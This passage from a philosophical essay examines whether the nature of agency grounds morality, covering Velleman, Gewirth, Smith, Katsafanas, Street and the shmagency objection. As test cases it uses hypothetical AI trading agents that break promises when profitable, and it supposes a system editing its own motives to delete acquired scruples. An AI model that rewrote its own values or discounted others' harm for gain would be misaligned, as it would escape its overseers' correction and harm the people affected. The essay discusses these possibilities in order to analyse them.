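None of this explains why a shared way of life should be moral. Part of the answer is that unnecessary exceptions make a way of life harder to understand, as Velleman notes in *Theory* (2009), a later chapter of the improvisation book. Honesty also makes people easier to understand. Hazlett quotes Velleman's conclusion that there is rational pressure toward ways of life with "universality, transparency, and mutuality", which are at least recognizable features of morality.

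Velleman calls practical reason "pro-moral" because this pressure favors morality without requiring anyone to act morally. In *Acting*, Velleman (2009) says that rational agency induces moral patterns, through a gradual and contingent process of reasoning together, but doesn't mandate them. He wants a position between two views he treats as opposites, Kant's view that immorality is irrational and the British philosopher Bernard Williams's view that morality is optional. Velleman (2013) has little hope for the stronger idea that we are moral because being a person includes accepting moral norms.

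By 2015 Velleman was also defending a form of relativism, on which moralities are valid only locally and what counts as a reason depends on the attitudes a community has converged on. One of his examples is a mugging, in which robber and victim understand each other very well. To get the wallet, the robber needs the victim to recognize the scenario and play his part, and "No false moves!" means "Stick to the scenario!"

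### Does every agent have the aim?

Clark (2014), in *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, grants for the sake of argument that every action aims at making sense, but denies that this gives all agents a common aim. Anyone searching for his keys must aim to find them, but there needn't be anything that all searchers aim to find. Similarly, a man making shrimp Alfredo may aim to make sense in whatever he does about the dish, yet sigh without any such aim while he cooks. Another agent may never have heard of shrimp Alfredo. If each action has only its own local aim, agents share no motive that could ground universal reasons.

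Velleman replies that local aims couldn't do the work of choosing. Before the cook has decided on shrimp, he is comparing it with other things he might do, and he aims to do whichever makes more sense. That aim can't be about shrimp in particular. The reply seems right for any agent that compares options, as reflective agents do. Strictly, it establishes only an aim wide enough to cover the options being compared, but an agent that can weigh any option against any other would need a fully general one. (Velleman also claims that the aim validates itself, which matters mainly for the shmagency objection.)

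Clark's more serious objection is that even if all agents want to understand themselves, what makes sense for each may always depend on the desires it happens to have. Grief, for example, makes sense of crying only for someone who is grieving. The shared aim might then give agents no reasons in common. Clark notes that the pro-moral argument might still work, since people with different desires could come to want more moral things under pressure to make sense to one another. But it would then be an argument about how a community is likely to develop.

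Rees (2014), in *Are intelligible agents square?*, raises a different doubt by pointing out that people sometimes act out of character on purpose, doing things that fit neither their own conception of themselves nor anyone else's. For example, a cautious accountant might go skydiving because nobody, including her, would expect it.

Velleman's earlier work suggests an answer. Williams had pointed out to him that a person can try to let her reflexes take over and still end up consciously controlling what she does. Velleman answered that she is still trying to control her behavior while also trying, at a different level, to stop controlling it. The accountant could likewise be acting against her self-image while knowing exactly what she is doing and why. She is jumping because she is sick of being cautious.

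This saves the claim that she is acting, but if being tired of one's character makes acting against it intelligible, almost any deliberate act will make sense under some description. Velleman can say that some acts make *more* sense than others, and he needs to, because otherwise the aim would hardly constrain what people do.

### Making more sense by getting worse

Velleman argues that a lazy person with ambitions would make more sense to herself if she overcame her laziness, because it conflicts with her ambitions. Rees points out that this assumes she can't drop the ambitions instead, or would make less sense if she did. Rees also argues that some vicious people would make less sense, to themselves and to others, if they reformed, and that some would make more sense if they got worse. A bully who occasionally feels sorry for his victims has a conflict of this kind, and he could end it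 by no longer feeling sorry for them.

Hazlett describes a committed racist who couldn't make sense of herself if she shared a drinking fountain with people of a race she despises. He thinks the theory has a conservative tilt, since it never tells people to change in ways that wouldn't make sense given how they currently see themselves. On his reading, Velleman accepts that people who can't make honest sense of themselves without traditional gender roles shouldn't give them up.

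Velleman has a partial defense. He allows that people trying a new way of life may have to pretend at first, so the members of a community can change who they are. He also never promised that every agent would have most reason to be good. Still, the objection is strong against treating self-understanding as the source of *all* reasons. If the bully really would make more sense without his pity, the theory implies that he has a reason to get rid of it, and that seems wrong however things turn out for his community in the long run.

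### A ruthless agent among its own kind

Unlike the bully, who has some pity to lose, imagine a market of trading systems simpler than the copper trader discussed earlier. Each wants only profit and keeps a contract only if breaking it would lose money. They all know this about one another, so they demand deposits. One of them can make an extra $300,000 by breaking a promise and would forfeit a deposit of $200,000. It predicts that it will break the promise, breaks it, and can explain why. If the deposit had been $400,000, it would have delivered. Any other trader that knew the two figures could have predicted either result.

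This trader is close to ideal by Velleman's standard, because one motive explains everything it does, its picture of itself is accurate, and it never suffers from weakness of will. If it started sparing weaker rivals out of pity, its conduct would be harder to explain, at least until the pity became a settled trait. So the aim of self-understanding gives it a reason to stay as it is.

The other traders don't add much pressure to change. Each interprets the others by assuming, correctly, that they want what it wants. They would develop shared scenarios for posting deposits, making threats and surrendering goods to a stronger party, much as the mugger and his victim do. Their way of life could even have the three features that Velleman associates with morality: the same rule applies to everyone, no trader hides what it is, and each expects the treatment it gives.

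Velleman thinks an agent can get away with being inscrutable only on rare occasions, so there would be some pressure against deception. But a trader that lies whenever lying is profitable isn't inscrutable. The others would learn to ignore what it says and look at its deposit. The result would be reliable signals and stable conventions, which are worth having and might prevent some pointless fights, but don't involve any regard for the rival that goes bankrupt.

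Velleman could fairly answer that he was writing about human beings, who have a drive toward sociality that these traders lack. Humans also feel affection, shame and resentment from the start, so a way of life that makes sense of their motives has to include caring about people. But he would then be conceding the main point, that most of the moral content comes from these motives and not from the aim of self-understanding. A community that starts with only the profit motive would be under pressure to become more coherent, but it could do so without becoming kinder.

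The pressure would be greater on a ruthless trader that had to do business with honest firms and needed them to understand it. It would have to learn their scenarios, including the one in which a promise settles what to do. The strength of this pressure depends on how much the trader needs to be understood. A system that could predict its partners accurately, and get what it wanted without their being able to predict it, would have much less reason to become like them. If it could also edit its own motives, it could make itself easier to understand by deleting any scruples it had acquired.

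## How much morality other accounts of agency yield

Four other derivations, besides Korsgaard's and Velleman's, start respectively from what every agent needs, what would make an agent ideal, how motives work, and what it is to value anything. The copper trader, which can profit by breaking its promise to a small rival, is a useful test for all of them.

### Gewirth: from needs to rights

Alan Gewirth, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that anyone who acts at all must accept equal rights for all agents, on pain of contradiction. He reasons from inside the agent's point of view:

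1. I act for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth pursuing.
3. I can't pursue any purpose without freedom and well-being, so these are necessary goods for me.
4. I must have freedom and well-being.
5. So I have a right to them, and others ought not to interfere with them.
6. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent with purposes has the same right, and I ought to respect it.

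Gewirth defines freedom as controlling one's behavior by unforced choice. Well-being covers the general conditions for acting successfully, including life, health and keeping what one already has. Gewirth counts being lied to or having a promise broken as a loss of what one has, so if the argument works, the trader has to deliver the copper.

Most of the steps are fairly safe. The trader can't pursue profit, or anything else, if somebody has seized its accounts or switched it off. Generalizing from one agent to all agents is also easier to defend than it looks. An agent that claimed the right only because it is unusually clever would have to accept that it would not have the right if it were less clever, even though it would need freedom and well-being just as much.

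The difficult step is from needing freedom to having a right to it. Gewirth defends this step by arguing that an agent that denies having the right must hold that others may take its freedom away. But the agent also holds that it must have its freedom, and it can't consistently hold both.

An agent can consistently accept both "I must have freedom" and "others may take it", because the first describes what he needs for his purposes and the second concerns what others have reason to do. A burglar needs the alarm to be off, but he doesn't have to think that the homeowner did anything wrong by leaving it on. Gewirth could rightly answer that a burglar can give up burglary, while no agent can give up needing freedom, but a need that never goes away is still not a reason for anybody else. Bernard Williams made the related point in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that an agent who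 doesn't make a rule against interference hasn't thereby made one permitting it, because he may not be making rules for other people at all.

Defenders reply that the right is only prudential when the agent first claims it, since the claim rests on the agent's own interests, and that it becomes moral when the agent generalizes. Deryck Beyleveld answered dozens of objections to Gewirth in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991). But the defenders' reply faces a dilemma about what "others ought not to interfere" means. If it means that the trader's interests require others to stay out of its way, generalizing leads only to universal egoism, which the trader can accept while it sells the copper elsewhere. If it means that others have a reason to hold back, generalizing would protect the rival, but the claim no longer follows from what the trader needs.

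Gewirth shows that all agents, including artificial ones, will have certain needs in common, but this does not yet establish a moral conclusion.

### Smith: what an ideal agent would want

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that people have reason to do what they would want if they were fully rational, and that fully rational people would all converge on the same basic desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he concedes that his argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each make their views as coherent as they can, yet only one ends up a utilitarian. Smith could not say which of them reasoned from bad premises without already knowing which moral claims are true.

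His new argument tries to do without moral premises. An agent, on this account, is anything that can find out what the world is like and realize its desires in it. "Agent" is also a kind that comes with its own standard, like "parasite". A good parasite lives well at its host's expense, and a good agent is good at knowing things and getting what it wants. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, gets from there to morality roughly as follows:

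1. An ideal agent has these capacities to the maximum and has them robustly, so that it would keep them even if circumstances were somewhat different.
2. Agents last over time. If an agent merely happens not to want to deceive or sabotage its later self, its later capacities depend on luck.
3. So an ideal agent must want to keep its capacities going and must want not to interfere with their later use.
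4. Other agents can also deceive it, sabotage it or fail to help it, so its capacities are robust only if their good behavior isn't a matter of luck either.
5. So ideal agents live among other ideal agents, and all of them want everyone to have these capacities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
6. An ordinary agent has reason to do what its ideal counterpart would want it to do in its circumstances.

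Everyone therefore has a reason to help, a reason not to interfere, and otherwise a reason to do whatever they like. The protected group is large, because infants and many animals can know things and realize desires even though they can't think about reasons.

The trader's ideal counterpart would presumably want the trader to deliver, but it is hard to tell how strongly. Smith holds that the best option is the one whose mix of helping, not interfering and living as one likes most resembles the mix in a world of ideal agents, and he expects the weights of these three to be vague. What counts as interference is also vague. Breaking the promise wrecks the rival's plans, but so might honestly outbidding it for its next contract. Smith thinks communities will need social rules to settle much of this.

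A bigger problem is the step to wanting to help *everyone*. The trader is protected by other agents' wish to leave it alone, not by its own wish to leave them alone, which protects them. Similarly, a parasite's success is most robust where hosts don't resist, but it doesn't follow that a good parasite is gentle, because this is a fact about which hosts suit the parasite.

Smith considers ways an agent could be secure without caring about others. Its desires might happen to harmonize with theirs, it might dominate them, or it might be causally isolated from them. He rejects all of these as fragile, because the agent would be in trouble if things were slightly different. He has a point about domination, since a defense with a 1% chance of failing each year has only about a 37% chance of lasting a century. But goodwill can fail too. Smith makes it robust by supposing that ideal agents who lost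 their goodwill would use self-control to behave well anyway, and a defender of domination could just as easily suppose that the dominant agent has backup defenses.

Kathryn Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, tries to close the gap by arguing that agents depend on one another for resources and for freedom from interference, and can't know in advance whom they will need. An agent that damages anyone's capacities might therefore be damaging its own future, and only an agent that wants to help and not hinder everyone can be sure to avoid this. But helping can also backfire. The rival might rescue the trader one day, or it might use the profits from its copper to drive the trader out of business, and if bare possibilities count, both of these do. Lindeman raises the problem in a note and suggests only that a proviso about what is possible for the agent might cover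 it.

Lindeman is more convincing about whether ideal agents must preserve themselves at all. Michael Bukoski had objected that a good missile destroys itself. Lindeman answers that a missile's job has an end point and realizing one's desires doesn't. Eating a peach ends the desire to eat it, but nobody completes the task of caring for their family or staying healthy. That seems right about people, but less so about an AI system set up to deliver one shipment and then shut down, because its job is much more like the missile's.

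Eric Wiland compared constitutivists to people who claim to pull rabbits out of hats, a remark quoted in Smith's *The Magic of Constitutivism* (2015). David Enoch pursues this suspicion in "Constitutivism: On Rabbits, Hats, and Holy Grails" (2020), asking Smith why anyone should care about the function of agency. Enoch objects that defining a reason as what an ideal agent would want for us is a linguistic solution to a substantive problem. Lindeman replies that nobody has to show that we must care about the function of agency, as long as it explains a set of reasons that everyone has.

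Enoch seems to have the stronger argument here. Smith prefers his conception of an ideal agent to the Humean one because it makes ideal agents more robust. Robustness is sensible to want, but it is an odd test of which theory of reasons is true. A trader that expects to do well alone could agree that everybody would be safer in a community of ideal agents and still question whether this has any bearing on the copper.

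### Katsafanas: approval and resistance

Katsafanas thinks that both Korsgaard and Velleman start with a minimal account of action and then switch to a richer one. Velleman's arguments show at most that agents want *some* knowledge of what they are doing, while his conclusions require agents who want as much as they can get. Someone can have the first aim without the second, just as a person can want to know about quantum physics and be happy with a popular book.

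Katsafanas's own account has two constitutive aims, the first of which he calls agential activity. When people act reflectively, they aim to approve of what they are doing, in a way that would survive learning more about their motives. Someone who deliberately snubs a colleague may meet this aim, while someone who keeps avoiding the colleague out of anxiety she hasn't noticed may not, if she would stop approving once she noticed it. Katsafanas admits that this aim has very little content by itself, because it doesn't restrict what people approve of. For example, a torturer could understand exactly why he enjoys his work and still approve of it.

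The other aim comes from Nietzsche's psychology of drives. A drive aims at a kind of activity, and its objects are only occasions for that activity. The aggressive drive, for example, doesn't go away once it has found a target. Katsafanas argues that anyone moved by drives keeps looking for resistance to overcome, which is what Nietzsche meant by will to power. Katsafanas says, for instance, that he aims both to write his chapter and to write it in a way that creates difficulties for him. If this aim is behind every action, people who want to keep approving of their own actions must either approve of the aim or deplore acting altogether.

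The resulting reasons are inescapable, but Katsafanas allows in *Constitutivism* that constitutive reasons could in principle be weak and always be outweighed by others. He thinks his own principles rule out some ethical views and favor others without singling out one as correct. They would presumably rule out an ideal of perfect rest, on which the best life contains no struggle. Ordinary prohibitions on cheating and cruelty don't follow from them. The trader might even spare its rival on these grounds and go after a bigger firm, because ruining such a small one is too easy.

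It is also doubtful that every agent has the second aim. The argument for it relies on claims about human motivation, and an artificial agent may not have drives. A trader that always takes the easiest route to profit, and would welcome a world with no obstacles, can still weigh its options and act on them. The complaint about Velleman may apply here too. Even if every human action aims at some resistance, it doesn't follow that people have more reason to seek more of it.

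### Street: an ideally coherent Caligula

Sharon Street wrote her doctorate under Korsgaard and shares some of her premises, but reaches a very different conclusion. Street starts from valuing, which she defines as taking oneself to have a reason. Katsafanas lists three features that she thinks distinguish valuing from merely wanting:

- Someone who values an end also values whatever she is fully aware is a necessary means to it.
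- Valuing involves a wide range of emotions.
- The valuer experiences specific features of the world as calling for specific responses.

Street agrees with Kantians that nobody can value something while thinking, in full awareness, that there is no reason at all to value it. Korsgaard argues that this demand for reasons leads back to the value of humanity. Street thinks it leads only to other things the person values. In her view, these values support one another, and the only standard for them as a whole is coherence.

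On Street's view, an ideally coherent Caligula, a character Allan Gibbard invented, has most reason to torture people and isn't making a mistake. She defends this implication in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the relevant facts, chooses effective means, and has no pity or wish for affection that would conflict with his aim.

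Street defends this view partly by arguing that such a person would be very strange. The historical emperor probably wanted admiration and feared his enemies, so someone could have argued with him from his own values. A Caligula without any of these motives is more like an alien, so it is less surprising that he lacks our reasons. The rest of us can still call him cruel and lock him up, since *our* values give us plenty of reason to.

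The other three accounts don't show that Caligula is making a mistake either. He needs his freedom, but he can guard it without claiming a right to it. He can admit, without caring, that an ideal agent in Smith's sense would want to help people. The aims in Katsafanas's account seem to allow Caligula to keep torturing people if he approves of his motives and finds the torture challenging. Street's account is the most secure of the four because it makes the most modest claims.

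It also implies that an agent's morality comes from the values it starts with. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), Street argued that natural selection has strongly shaped those values in humans. If we had evolved more like lions, males might think they should kill other males' offspring. Descendants of today's AI systems would likewise begin reflecting with whatever values selection and design had given them, and making those values coherent wouldn't add kinder ones.

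### The thin-basis problem

These results make it possible to state the thin-basis problem exactly. Let C be any account of what makes something an agent.

- If C is so minimal that nothing could weigh options and pursue ends without meeting it, then C yields little more than coherence and taking the means to one's ends. Caligula complies with both.
- If C is rich enough to yield regard for others, then something could weigh options and pursue ends without meeting C. Such a being can decline the norms that come from C.

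A constitutivist who defends the minimal C and then draws conclusions from the rich one is equivocating. Nobody has proved that every possible C has one of these defects. Katsafanas says it would be "astonishing", not impossible, to get a reason to help others out of mere goal-directed movement. The evidence for the problem comes from attempts such as Gewirth's and Smith's, which both start from something thin and introduce regard for others at a step that the starting point doesn't support.

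Shmagency objections may apply even to the minimal norms. *Rationality, Shmationality* argues that constitutivist accounts of structural rationality, which concerns how an agent's attitudes fit together, also face them.

One reply is to accept the problem and claim less for constitutivism. Katsafanas holds that constitutive norms need not be the only norms and could exist alongside irreducible moral truths or reasons that depend on what people want. This is coherent, but it leaves most of morality to those other sources. Hanson (2024), in *How and When to be a Constitutivist*, argues that constitutivism fits norms of belief better than it fits moral norms. If that is right, a very capable AI system might have to respect the evidence about how much its victims suffer without having to care about their suffering.

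The more interesting reply is to be a pluralist about agency. Perhaps there are many kinds of agent, and moral norms rest on the kind that humans are. Humans can't survive childhood without care, they resent being used, and they want to be able to justify themselves to one another. Evolution could have gone differently, so these traits are contingent, but they are also deeply entrenched, and few people could get rid of them by trying. For a human being, norms that rest on such traits might be as good as inescapable. When Allen is planning to murder his uncle, it doesn't matter that some possible Martian would have no reason to refrain. (Allen himself, who feels no compunction, may be a harder case for the pluralist.)

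This is an attractive theory of human ethics, but it doesn't carry over to descendants of a different kind, which might lack these traits. Today's language models learn from human writing and may pick up much of the human kind of agency from it. But the traits are entrenched in humans because human nature changes slowly and is hard to redesign, whereas developers redesign models all the time. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of keeping a trait, and selection neither favors nor opposes it. The trait then has about an 8% chance of surviving fifty generations. Selection might favor the trait, but that would have to be shown separately.

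The pluralist also can't call the descendants defective for having lost the trait, because on the pluralist's view they are a different kind of agent with their own norms. A cat, similarly, isn't a defective human for lacking the concept of a promise. Human norms would still bind the people who build the early systems, including when they choose what to build. But the original hope was for norms that would bind the descendants themselves, even when no human is left to influence them.

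| Account | Feature of agency | Norm derived | Regard for others secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard | Unity under a principle | Act only on laws that all rational beings could share | Full, but only if reasons can't be private |
| Velleman | Wanting to make sense of oneself | Do what makes sense given what one is like | Some pressure toward it among agents who already have social motives |
| Gewirth | Needing freedom and well-being | Respect every agent's right to both | Extensive if needs give rise to rights, otherwise none |
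| Smith | Capacities to know the world and realize desires | Help, don't interfere, and otherwise do as you like | Wide but vague, and only if robustness requires goodwill toward everyone |
| Katsafanas | Stable approval of one's actions, and seeking resistance | Reject values that conflict with these aims | None directly |
| Street | Valuing something | Be coherent and take the means to one's ends | Only what the agent's own values already include |

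## The shmagency objection and the replies to it

David Enoch argued in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) that even if one of these derivations shows that a norm with moral content follows from what it is to be an agent, the norm would still lack authority. He grants constitutivists any account of agency and any norms they derive from it. He objects only to the inference from "this norm is part of being an agent" to "you have a reason to comply with it".

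### Enoch's argument

The argument starts from games. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) illustrates it with a chess player in a building about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct move, but the player should get up and leave. The aim of chess gives her reasons only if she has a reason to be playing.

Enoch thinks the same holds for agency. He imagines a shmagent, a being very much like an agent but without the feature that the norms come from. If Korsgaard is right about agency, a shmagent doesn't aim to constitute itself. If Velleman is right, it has no interest in making sense of itself. When a constitutivist points out that it therefore isn't an agent, the shmagent answers, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." It is happy to perform "shmactions" instead of actions. Spelled out, the argument runs:

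1. Agency has a constitutive norm, N. (Enoch grants this.)
2. A norm that is constitutive of an activity gives someone reasons only if she has a reason to engage in that activity.
3. So N gives someone reasons only if she has a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent.
4. N can't supply that reason, because whether N gives her any reasons is exactly what depends on it.
5. So if anyone has reasons to comply with N, at least one reason comes from somewhere other than the nature of agency.

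Enoch concludes only that constitutivism can't be the whole explanation of where reasons come from. He doesn't deny that people have a reason to be agents. But his conclusion is still a problem for constitutivists, who wanted to show that Allen has a reason not to murder his uncle, regardless of what Allen wants. If Enoch is right, they have shown only that Allen has such a reason if he has a reason to be an agent, which makes the requirement hypothetical again, like the reason to go to the movies.

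Appealing to a wider category that includes both agents and shmagents doesn't help, because Enoch can imagine a being outside that category too. Constitutivists have to show either that agency differs from chess in a way that makes step 2 false of agency, or that N can supply the missing reason.

### Asking from outside and from inside

The question "Why should I be an agent?" has two versions. In the external version, a being that is not an agent wants a reason to become one. In the internal version, someone who is already an agent wants a reason to remain one, or to care about an aim she finds in herself. Velleman drew the distinction by asking whether the shmagent is making a choice or "an autonomish shmoice".

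People often ask mild forms of the internal question. As Silverstein points out, a patient who wonders whether to have a general anesthetic is considering whether to suspend her agency for an hour. An alienated agent asks the troubling form. She admits that she can't leave the game but plays it "half-heartedly, indeed under protest".

Enoch argued in 2006 that constitutive norms might be as arbitrary as the desires people happen to have, and returned to the challenge in *Shmagency Revisited* (2010). He describes himself there as a grudging patriot. He thinks patriotism is unjustified, but the anthem and the national tennis team still move him, and he has tried and failed to stop caring about them. Someone who told him that he does care would be right, but he still wouldn't know why he *should*.

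### Three senses of "inescapable"

Most constitutivists reply that agency isn't like chess because nobody can get out of it. This could mean at least three things:

- Metaphysically inescapable: an agent is always acting, and even trying not to act is an action.
- Psychologically inescapable: the aim behind action is so deeply rooted that nobody can get rid of it.
- Dialectically inescapable: anyone who asks for a reason is already exercising agency in asking.

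The metaphysical claim that agency is inescapable is weaker than it sounds. People leave agency temporarily when they fall asleep and permanently when they die. Perhaps nobody can leave it on purpose without acting one last time. But Silverstein observes that nobody can leave an office without first doing something in it, and that doesn't make the office inescapable. A being that loses the constitutive features of agency does stop being an agent, but this doesn't distinguish agency from chess, since a game that loses the constitutive features of chess also stops being chess.

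Psychological inescapability doesn't help either, as the grudging patriot shows. Enoch, quoted in Leffler's *New Shmagency Worries* (2019), says that getting from "you inescapably do this" to "you should do this" is no easier than getting there from "you actually do this". A craving that an addict can't get rid of has no more authority than one she could drop tomorrow. If anything, a norm that rested on an aim the agent despised and couldn't remove would seem more like a symptom than a reason.

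That leaves the dialectical sense.

### Ferrero: no place to stand

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, argues that agency differs from any game in two ways. First, agency has the largest "jurisdiction". Playing chess is acting, but so is quitting chess or wondering whether to take it up. Second, agency is closed under its own operation. A chess player can ask whether chess is worth her time without making any chess moves, but someone who asks whether to be an agent is still exercising agency, because she is weighing reasons for and against a course of action.

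Ferrero accepts that shmagents, beings wholly indifferent to reasons, could exist. But he argues that such a being couldn't demand a reason, since demanding reasons is part of what it is indifferent to. If it uttered the words of the shmagency objection, it would only be making the sounds, as a parrot might, and this would not threaten constitutivism.

The reply to the alienated agent is similar. Somebody playing chess at gunpoint may move the pieces without trying to win. She is alienated from chess but not from agency, because she is pretending for a good reason. To pretend to be an agent, she would have to pretend intentionally, which would make her an agent.

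Enoch replies that it doesn't matter whether anyone can occupy the skeptic's position. Suppose a philosopher publishes a paper arguing that nobody should write philosophy papers. She may be a hypocrite, but if her argument is sound, other philosophers still shouldn't write them. Similarly, showing that the shmagent contradicts itself doesn't explain why the norms of agency have authority over us.

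Ferrero can reply that the paper skeptic has an argument that writing papers is bad, whereas Enoch has no argument that agency is bad and only suggests that someone could ask from outside agency whether to be an agent. If nobody can, that suggestion fails. This seems right about the external version, but it leaves the positive question open, because, as Ferrero says, closure does not guarantee that an agent who asks whether to be one will get the answer yes.

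Hille Paakkunainen, another defender of constitutivism, doubts that closure even prevents the shmagent from raising its question. A being that never acted might still think. It could understand Enoch's paper and wonder whether *agents* have any reason to be agents, much as a civilian can wonder whether soldiers have reason to obey orders. This is a theoretical question about others, so asking it wouldn't make the being an agent. If such a being is possible, agency is unavoidable only for someone asking what she herself should do.

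### Velleman: the aim that approves of itself

Velleman's reply to Enoch has two parts. The first is about when a question makes sense. "How does one win?" has no answer until somebody names a game, and then the rules determine the answer. Velleman thinks "What should I choose?" is similar because choosing is a move within agency. The constitutive aim of agency therefore determines which choices are correct, including the choice of whether to be an agent.

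But many questions about games are not like "How does one win?" Paakkunainen describes a chess player who will probably lose his home unless he loses a particular game. He can intelligibly ask which move to make, and the right one is bad by the standards of chess. Velleman's argument works only if questions about what to choose are like "How does one win?" rather than like this player's question, which is what Enoch disputes.

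Second, Velleman claims that the constitutive aim validates itself. An agent can ask whether to keep trying to make sense of itself, and for Velleman the answer depends on whether doing so would make sense. He thinks it would, because a being that tries to understand what it is doing generally becomes easier to understand. If he is right, the aim itself provides a reason to pursue it, and step 4 of Enoch's argument is false.

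Ferrero has a good reply to the worry that this is circular. Asking what standard answers practical questions is different from asking whether someone should go on living by it. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal even if nobody ever has a reason to play. Likewise, an agent can use the standards of practical reasoning to ask whether to remain an agent without trying to prove that they are the right standards. The answer could also be no, which would be odd if the reasoning merely assumed its conclusion.

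If an agent discovered that she had no reason to be an agent, she ought to stop responding to reasons at once. But any step she took to stop would be another response to a reason. Ferrero suggests that this paradox may make it doubtful whether one can sensibly ask for a justification of one's present agency.

Even if judging a standard by its own test isn't viciously circular, passing that test doesn't show that the standard has authority. Suppose the first rule of some game is "Prefer playing this game to doing anything else." The rule passes its own test, but people who have never heard of the game have no reason to take it up.

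The aim of self-understanding may not always pass the test either. The ruthless trader described earlier accurately sees itself as a system that cares only about profit. If it asked whether understanding itself was worthwhile apart from profit, "no" would be the answer that made most sense given what it is like. So by Velleman's standard, the trader should treat that standard as arbitrary. It would presumably still want to understand itself, but only because traders that don't know what they are doing tend to lose money.

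### Silverstein: what it is to be a reason

Silverstein defends constitutivism without relying on inescapability or self-approval. If action constitutively aimed at pleasure, for example, the fact that a nap would be pleasant would be a reason to take one. On Silverstein's view, this fact would need no further source of authority, because to be a reason for action just is to serve action's constitutive aim. The connection between agency and reasons is metaphysical, so it doesn't depend on whether agency is a good thing.

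This answers the internal question. People who chase pleasure too hard often get less of it, so an agent in this example might do best to suspend its agency now and then. Enoch thought that a norm with such implications would undermine itself. Silverstein replies that the norm has authority because the person deliberating is already an agent. Similarly, a country's laws can allow people to emigrate and still be just as binding on those who stay.

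Silverstein holds that the external question makes no sense, because something that can't act for reasons has no reasons to act. Nobody thinks that a sleeper has a reason to wake up that she could act on while asleep. Enoch can say that shmagents have reasons for shmaction instead, but one could also coin "raction" for whatever rocks do, and this wouldn't show that rocks have reasons for raction.

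According to Silverstein, Enoch acknowledges that a metaphysical explanation of this kind may be available. That leaves a fairly narrow disagreement about whether being a reason just is serving the constitutive aim. If it is, step 2 is false of agency; otherwise, constitutivism is false, whether or not anyone has ever thought of shmagents.

Silverstein shows that the identity would answer Enoch, but doesn't offer independent evidence for it. If someone thinks that another person's pain is a reason to help, whatever anybody aims at, Silverstein gives her no grounds for changing her mind. The obvious way to test the identity is to check whether a proposed aim yields the reasons people seem to have. The aim Velleman proposes does badly on this test, because it gives the bully a reason to get rid of his pity.

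### Paakkunainen: no reason to be an agent is needed

Paakkunainen rejects the demand for a reason to be an agent. Facts about agency could explain why people have the reasons they have without any further reason, just as the way objects' surfaces reflect light can explain why they are red without any further red thing.

She adds that such a reason wouldn't help constitutivists even if it existed. If it came from the nature of agency, they would have to explain it in the same way as every other reason. If it came from somewhere else, constitutivism wouldn't explain all reasons. So it doesn't matter whether a shmagent, or anyone else, can ask for the reason.

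This is probably the best of the replies. It identifies an assumption in step 2, that only a reason can give rise to reasons, and points out that explanations in general don't work that way. It also shows why it was a mistake to spend so much effort on who can say what to whom.

But it is a reply to an objection and doesn't by itself show that agency gives anyone reasons. Paakkunainen describes a made-up game of stealing food from children, which has its own standards for playing well, and a player who can't stop playing. Those standards plainly don't give him a reason to steal. Constitutivists need to explain why the standards of agency are any different, as she accepts.

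Her own sketch of an explanation has two steps. The first, which many philosophers accept, is that reasons are the considerations someone takes into account when deliberating well. The second is that deliberating well is simply deliberating well by the standards of agency. The second step needs support, because a jewel thief can deliberate well *as a jewel thief*, and this doesn't settle what he has reason to do.

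She proposes that philosophers support it by working out the standards of agency on independent grounds, then seeing how closely good deliberation by those standards matches our most important judgments about reasons. A very close match would be hard to dismiss as a coincidence.

None of the accounts discussed so far does well on this test. A minimal account requires coherence and effective means, and by those standards Caligula deliberates perfectly. Korsgaard's account would do much better, but only because it claims that every agent must treat other people's reasons as its own, and her arguments don't establish that claim.

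### Tiffany and the two conceptions of agency

Evan Tiffany thinks the shmagency objection is essentially correct, though not in the form Enoch gave it. He accepts that *some* kind of agency is inescapable for anyone who raises the question, but he accuses constitutivists of changing what they mean by "agency". They defend the authority of their norms by pointing to a capacity so basic that anyone who questions it has it, then use a much richer account of agency to explain what the norms require. A shmagent can therefore admit that it acts for reasons and still ask why it should act only on universal laws, or care about making sense of itself.

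So the thin-basis problem affects authority as well as content, because Ferrero's argument covers only the minimal capacity and not the richer accounts.

Ferrero's own paper illustrates the problem, because its whole defense relies on a very general concept of agency, the capacity to act in response to reasons and to ask for and give them. Ferrero grants that this concept may be too thin to yield substantive norms, and expects more from specific conceptions such as Korsgaard's or Velleman's. But the paper shows only that the general capacity is inescapable. The copper trader has that capacity, because it can compare $300,000 with the risk of a lawsuit, defend its decision and ask others to defend theirs. Having the capacity doesn't commit the trader to giving weight to the rival's ruin.

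Leffler objects that Tiffany begs the question by assuming that there are minimal agents, for whom the richer commitments are optional. Constitutivists believe that everything in their account belongs to agency from the start, so a being without those commitments isn't an agent in any relevant sense. Tiffany would have to show that there is more than one kind of agent.

Leffler is right that if Korsgaard could show that even choosing between two desires commits an agent to the moral law, there would be no gap between the two conceptions for Tiffany to exploit. But this reply to the shmagency objection succeeds only if the derivation does, and constitutivists can't use inescapability to make up for missing steps. The derivations do have missing steps, so Tiffany's complaint stands for now.

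### Martians, Saturnians and shmideal advisers

Leffler revives the external version of the objection by describing two kinds of shmagents, Martians and Saturnians, that are nothing like rocks or parrots. The Martians are intelligent and well informed, and their behavior comes from ordinary beliefs and desires, but they don't act on maxims or universalize. The Saturnians are moved by "besires", single mental states that both represent the world and motivate them to act. On Korsgaard's theory, neither Martians nor Saturnians are agents.

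But a Martian can notice that one course of action would be painful and another pleasant, treat these facts as counting for and against, weigh them, and reach a conclusion. This looks like having reasons. The Martian can also ask whether it would do better to become an agent of Korsgaard's kind. The answer would matter to it, because becoming one would subject it to new norms. So at least one being outside agency, as Korsgaard defines it, can raise the external question.

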